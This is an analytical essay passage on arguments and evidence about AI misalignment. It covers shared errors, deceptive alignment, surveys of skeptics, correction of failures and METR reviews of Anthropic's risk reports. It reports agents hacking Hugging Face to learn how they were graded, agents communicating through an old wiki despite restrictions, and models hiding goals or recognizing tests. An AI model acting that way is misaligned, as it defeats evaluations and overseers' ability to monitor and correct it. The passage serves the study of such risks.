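Error-incoherence can't detect when different models fail in the same way, because it compares a model's answers only with that model's other answers and with the correct one. For example, if two models each wrongly answer B in 3 tries out of 30 and answer correctly in the rest, both have highly incoherent errors, even though they always make the same mistake.

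Shared errors also make combining answers less effective. Suppose five agents vote on whether a payment is legitimate, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, and the unanimous vote will make people more confident in the mistake.

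Therefore, even if a single model's errors are scattered, the harm may not be scattered when a society relies on many similar models. But the research on shared errors concerns ordinary mistakes, and it doesn't show that models would share a harmful goal.

### Long-term goals

None of these studies shows whether a model has a goal it would pursue across many separate tasks. Hägele and colleagues measured errors against known answers, Mazeika and colleagues measured stated choices, and METR measured success at assigned work. A model could do well or badly on any of these measures whether or not it had such a goal.

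The difficulty is greatest for deceptive alignment, where a model hides its real goal. RobertM thought the hot mess paper ruled this out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a deceptive model would consistently cause a particular unwanted outcome, which the method would record as bias. That is true if the test includes a situation where the model acts on its hidden goal. If the model gives the right answers throughout the test, its only measured errors will be ordinary mistakes, which may be highly incoherent. A low bias score would then reflect the model's good behaviour under observation.

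Incidents in real use sometimes show an agent evading a restriction or hiding what it did, but each incident is a single run. Investigators would need to repeat the same situation to learn whether the agent would do it 30 times out of 30 or only once. They would also need to vary the assigned task, because evading restrictions only to finish a task is a different problem from evading them whatever the task is.

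A direct test would follow the same model across many unrelated tasks and users and check whether its side effects consistently favor the same outcome. It would have to include situations where the model had a real opportunity to gain something and believed no one was watching. Such tests are hard to build because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested.

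## Do weaker premises persuade skeptics, and do they still justify action?

Tests for long-term goals are hard to build, so people have to rely partly on argument to decide how much to worry. Weakening the premise shifts a skeptic's doubt to whether wrong goals would lead to catastrophe, so the skeptic may be no more worried than before.

### What machine-learning researchers accept

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) picked about 28 machine-learning researchers at random from authors at three leading conferences and gave them eight introductory texts and talks. The researchers all went through the items in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

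The researchers' favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning. In their written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk.

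Commenters on the LessWrong version of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that liking a text isn't the same as changing one's mind. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, and one commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Carlsmith's argument extends to the disempowerment of humanity. Steinhardt's higher ranking therefore fits the idea that researchers accept an argument more readily when it stops short of catastrophe. But the texts also differed in author, style and subject, and the researchers could see who had written each one. The order near the top is also uncertain. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and a talk by Gates averaged 5.4, a gap that chance alone would produce about 29% of the time.

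*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly measured whether reading changed people's views. The 111 participants had graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned short passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

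The ratings of the statements reveal more about where the doubt lies:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
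| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

The first and third figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate those risks. They don't need a stronger argument in order to support some research, and a more plausible premise may not make them think the risk is larger.

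Field also found that the answers clustered into two outlooks: AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Dropping the premise about search does little to persuade someone with the first outlook, who doubts that AI will have goals of any kind. Explaining that "goal" can mean just a pattern in behaviour might help, but the person may then ask why such a pattern would be dangerous.

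Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Only 21% of participants knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many goals. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

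RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of surveyed researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is compatible with Field's 77%, because a researcher can think a risk deserves attention without ranking it first.

### How arguments affect the public

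AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument called "competent non-aligned agents", which is close to the wrong-goal premise. In this argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems so competent that they end up controlling the future. The summary doesn't require the systems to search according to an internal objective.

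In 2024, AI Impacts tested these arguments on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. Some read a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

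In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimates, 15% (roughly 75) lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average increase was about 1.3%. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least this large between the number moving up and the number moving down would arise about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the overall effect is a little uncertain.

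The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI as a catastrophic tool or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the one about competent non-aligned agents, came next. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A commenter noticed that it mentioned an expert estimate of around 5%, lower than many participants' starting estimates. This ranking is weak evidence because only about 45 people saw each argument. If it holds up, the public may be easier to persuade with arguments that assume little about what goes on inside an AI, but those arguments also describe different disasters.

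The first round had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. As in the study by Gates and Burns, people's approval of an argument was a poor guide to whether it persuaded them. The argument about music ranked third from the top for how compelling people found it and third from the bottom for raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered an estimate from 26% to 0%.

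Someone arguing that AI could be misaligned might prefer to describe only mild failures, for fear that talk of extinction will distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or saw no headlines. The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

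Reading about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported. But distraction could also happen outside public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show how stories about existential risk affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

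### Eight weeks of argument

A few minutes of reading may be too little to change a considered opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned participants were experts in the subject, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

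The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused their changes. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. (A reader did notice one omission. The concerned group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and the skeptics' version of that summary left this out.)

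The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. A weaker premise about training is mainly relevant to the question about goals.

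Convincing a skeptic that AI models will have wrong goals may do little on its own to raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose a skeptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance, all of it from models with wrong goals, and thinks there is a 50% chance that such a model will arise. The skeptic then gives catastrophe a 0.24% chance if one does arise, so becoming certain that one will arise would raise their total only to 0.24%. To get anywhere near 20%, the arguer would have to change the skeptic's mind about what happens once such a model exists.

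Weakening the conclusion brought the two sides much closer. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both the period and the range of outcomes had changed, so it is unclear which mattered more. Many of the skeptics evidently thought AI could do severe harm, but they expected it to take much longer. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

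The skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought this was reasonable because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if one fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is strong evidence against it. Another thought the concerned side had to use such arguments because it was predicting a break with historical precedent, whereas a skeptic can just point out that nothing like this has happened before. Both points are fair, but the need for a long argument doesn't make it more reliable.

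Demonstrations were more likely to change the skeptics' minds. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap. The experiments on goal misgeneralization don't meet the skeptics' demand either, because an agent that runs past a coin shows a wrong goal but not a dangerous capability.

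### A test of the premise itself

None of these studies varied the learned-optimizer premise. The texts and arguments differed in too many other ways to show whether anyone would find the case more convincing without it.

A direct test would give two groups the same argument with one sentence changed. The first group would read that training may produce a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective stored inside it. The second would read that training may produce a system that competently pursues a wrong goal, regardless of how it works internally. Each person would then estimate the chance that the premise is true, the chance of catastrophe if it is, and the overall chance of catastrophe.

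If the weaker premise only moves readers' doubt to a later step, the second group should give a higher first estimate and a lower second one, with little change in the third. Readers might not be so consistent, since some may find the version with search more believable because it gives them a mechanism to picture, even though it assumes more. Researchers would also need to run the test with and without counterarguments, given how much difference these made in the AI Impacts survey.

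### Skeptics who expect correction to work

Many informed skeptics accept that AI will fail often. In their well-known 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to find and fix these failures by ordinary means, as they have with earlier technologies. They also expect powerful AI to spread slowly through the economy, because a system will have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones.

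Self-driving cars show how well this can work. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo spent more than a decade developing its cars before opening a fully driverless taxi service. Waymo began in Phoenix suburbs with new roads and predictable weather, kept safety drivers in the first cars, and used what it learned there to prepare for harder conditions. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads.

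But Skorburg thinks AI agents based on language models are following nearly the opposite path. Companies have released agents that are very capable but much less reliable. For now, their unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover, because a plan to seize power would need many steps to go right. Skorburg doesn't expect that protection to last, and worries more that people will rebuild human work around AI to make it reliable.

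Correction works best when people notice a failure early, the damage is limited and the system doesn't resist being corrected. Most of the cases that clearly fit the wrong-goal premise without involving search meet these conditions. For example, if a lander follows red ground, engineers can retrain it after its first bad landing. A skeptic can therefore accept the weaker premise without alarm.

The reliability of correction still matters. Suppose 100 wrong goals arise that could each lead to catastrophe if nobody fixed them, and people have an independent 99% chance of fixing each in time. The chance that they fix all 100 is only about 37%. If the chance of fixing each were 99.99%, the chance of fixing all 100 would be about 99%. People also learn from earlier failures, which should improve their chances of fixing later ones, unless later systems are better at hiding their goals.

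Both sides could cite events from 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they present their own view as a middle ground between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

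In response, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Someone who trusts ordinary correction can count this as an example of it working. A critic can answer that the agents had already attacked an outside company by then, and that a more capable system might leave less time to react.

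Rare failures are harder to correct. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, gave about a 90% chance that current AI systems try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, and an 80% chance that, if so, this would stay true up to early superintelligence. Even then, RohanS thought the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10%, because of the few inputs on which the systems behave differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, expecting most of the risk to come from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. But he thought that systems that only rarely have bad goals could make that outcome significantly more likely.

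If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing the problem. A billion uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. Those failures could be useful warnings or a disaster, depending on what the model can do when it misbehaves.

### How strong a warning is it?

Rohin Shah thought the arguments for misalignment were good enough to justify work on alignment, but not to show that humanity is doomed without it. The second claim requires a much higher probability of catastrophe than the first. A 4% chance of catastrophe by this route would be a good reason to fund research, even though catastrophe would probably not happen that way.

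Shah also warns against treating every departure from perfect alignment as a disaster. An assistant that sometimes fails to ask a clarifying question when it knows it should isn't always trying to do what people want, but it is hardly an existential threat.

Skeptics who call the risk of an AI catastrophe speculative may be asking for too much certainty before acting. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Price objects that those who dismiss the risk this way ignore how people generally manage risk. An unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough, and there is no obvious reason not to care about both immediate and long-term risks.

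This reasoning needs some limit, since anyone can invent a story with enormous stakes. The weaker premise helps set one, because experiments have produced systems with wrong goals, so an arguer doesn't have to ask skeptics to believe in an untested mechanism. But those experiments support only the first step of the argument. And a measure is worth taking only if it reduces the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

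Some researchers are very concerned even though they consider parts of the evidence weak. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a co-author of the theorem about trained agents and shutdown, estimated about a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction within 15 years. Her main concern was misaligned power-seeking, yet she found the theoretical arguments for goal-directedness inconclusive and the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker than that for specification gaming. She attributed roughly 60% of her view to conceptual arguments and 40% to empirical examples. A superforecaster who distrusts conceptual arguments could therefore agree with her about every experiment and still give a much lower estimate.

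Good behaviour by current models doesn't settle the matter either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses great concern about future ones. The two views are consistent if the worst failures require abilities or opportunities that current models lack.

### How the choice of remedies changes

If the search premise is right, one possible remedy is to find a model's explicit objective and check it. As Barnett warned, this may fail if the model has only rules and no explicit objective.

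Developers can use remedies that target behaviour without assuming a particular mechanism for misalignment. They can vary the training data so that a wrong goal stops earning high scores, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a small share of a game's training levels. They can also test a model in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. These methods are less dependable against a deceptively aligned model, which might recognize the test.

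In the worked example, learned optimizers caused 5 units of expected harm and the added cases caused 2. Three hypothetical measures would reduce this harm. Better testing halves the harm from the added cases but not from learned optimizers. Inspecting models' internals halves the harm from learned optimizers but not from the added cases. A delay that gives researchers time to improve safety cuts all harm by 40%.

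| Measure | Harm prevented, counting only learned optimizers | Harm prevented, counting all wrong goals |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0 | 1.0 |
| Inspection | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Delay | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Moving to the weaker premise changes which measure looks best, from inspection when only learned optimizers count to delay when all wrong goals do, but it doesn't lower the value of any measure. Delay overtakes inspection once the added cases cause more than 1.25 units of expected harm, because 40% of 6.25 is 2.5.

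Costs could change the ranking again. If testing cost 0.5 units, inspection 2 and delay 3, then testing and inspection would each have a net benefit of 0.5, while delay would have a net loss of 0.2. Someone who counted only learned optimizers would reject testing as not worth its cost. The benefits of inspection and delay also overlap. Inspection would reduce the total harm from 7 to 4.5, and delay would then cut the remaining harm by 40%, so together they would save 4.3 units rather than the 5.3 obtained by adding their separate benefits.

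The weaker premise may therefore be most useful with people who don't believe in learned optimizers. Suppose a skeptic expects only 0.5 units of harm from them but accepts the 2 units from other cases. Inspection would then prevent 0.25 units of harm, and testing and delay would prevent 1 each. If testing is cheaper, the skeptic has a good reason to support it without accepting anything like a 20% chance of catastrophe. Someone more worried about learned optimizers may want the same tests but will also want inspection or a delay, so people who agree on the premise may agree on some measures but still disagree on the expensive ones.

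This example separates the roles of the different measures too neatly. Inspection might find a harmful rule as well as a harmful objective, and testing will catch some learned optimizers. A delay helps only if people use the time well. The example also treats the amount of harm as fixed, although the harm depends on what the models can do.

### When low risk depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic's assessment of its own models shows why the source of a low risk estimate matters. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that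 nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, the report rates safeguards as only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm. As stated, these claims apply whether or not a model contains a learned optimizer.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

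Of two risks that are equally low today, one can grow much more than the other. Suppose one company's model has a 20% chance of having a wrong goal and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Another company's model has a 0.1% chance of having a wrong goal and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The risk of catastrophe is 0.02% in both cases. If capabilities grow and the chance of a wrong goal stays the same, the first risk could rise to 20%, but the second could not exceed 0.1%. METR's explanation puts Anthropic's models closer to the first case, though METR gave no such numbers.

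The low rating therefore gives limited support to the skeptics who trust correction, because it is evidence that catastrophe wasn't close in mid-2026 but not that people had learned to find and fix wrong goals. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also based its reassurance partly on limited capabilities. It examined Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from two earlier models was very low but not negligible.

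Those capabilities are growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with much greater access to Anthropic's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to correct each generation of models before the next.

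Methods for measuring loss-of-control risk may not keep up with increasingly powerful AI systems. Cotra describes the science as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether such systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic lists related limitations in its own assessment, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would make it especially risky to wait for clear evidence of danger, because better tests and tools for inspecting models take time to develop.
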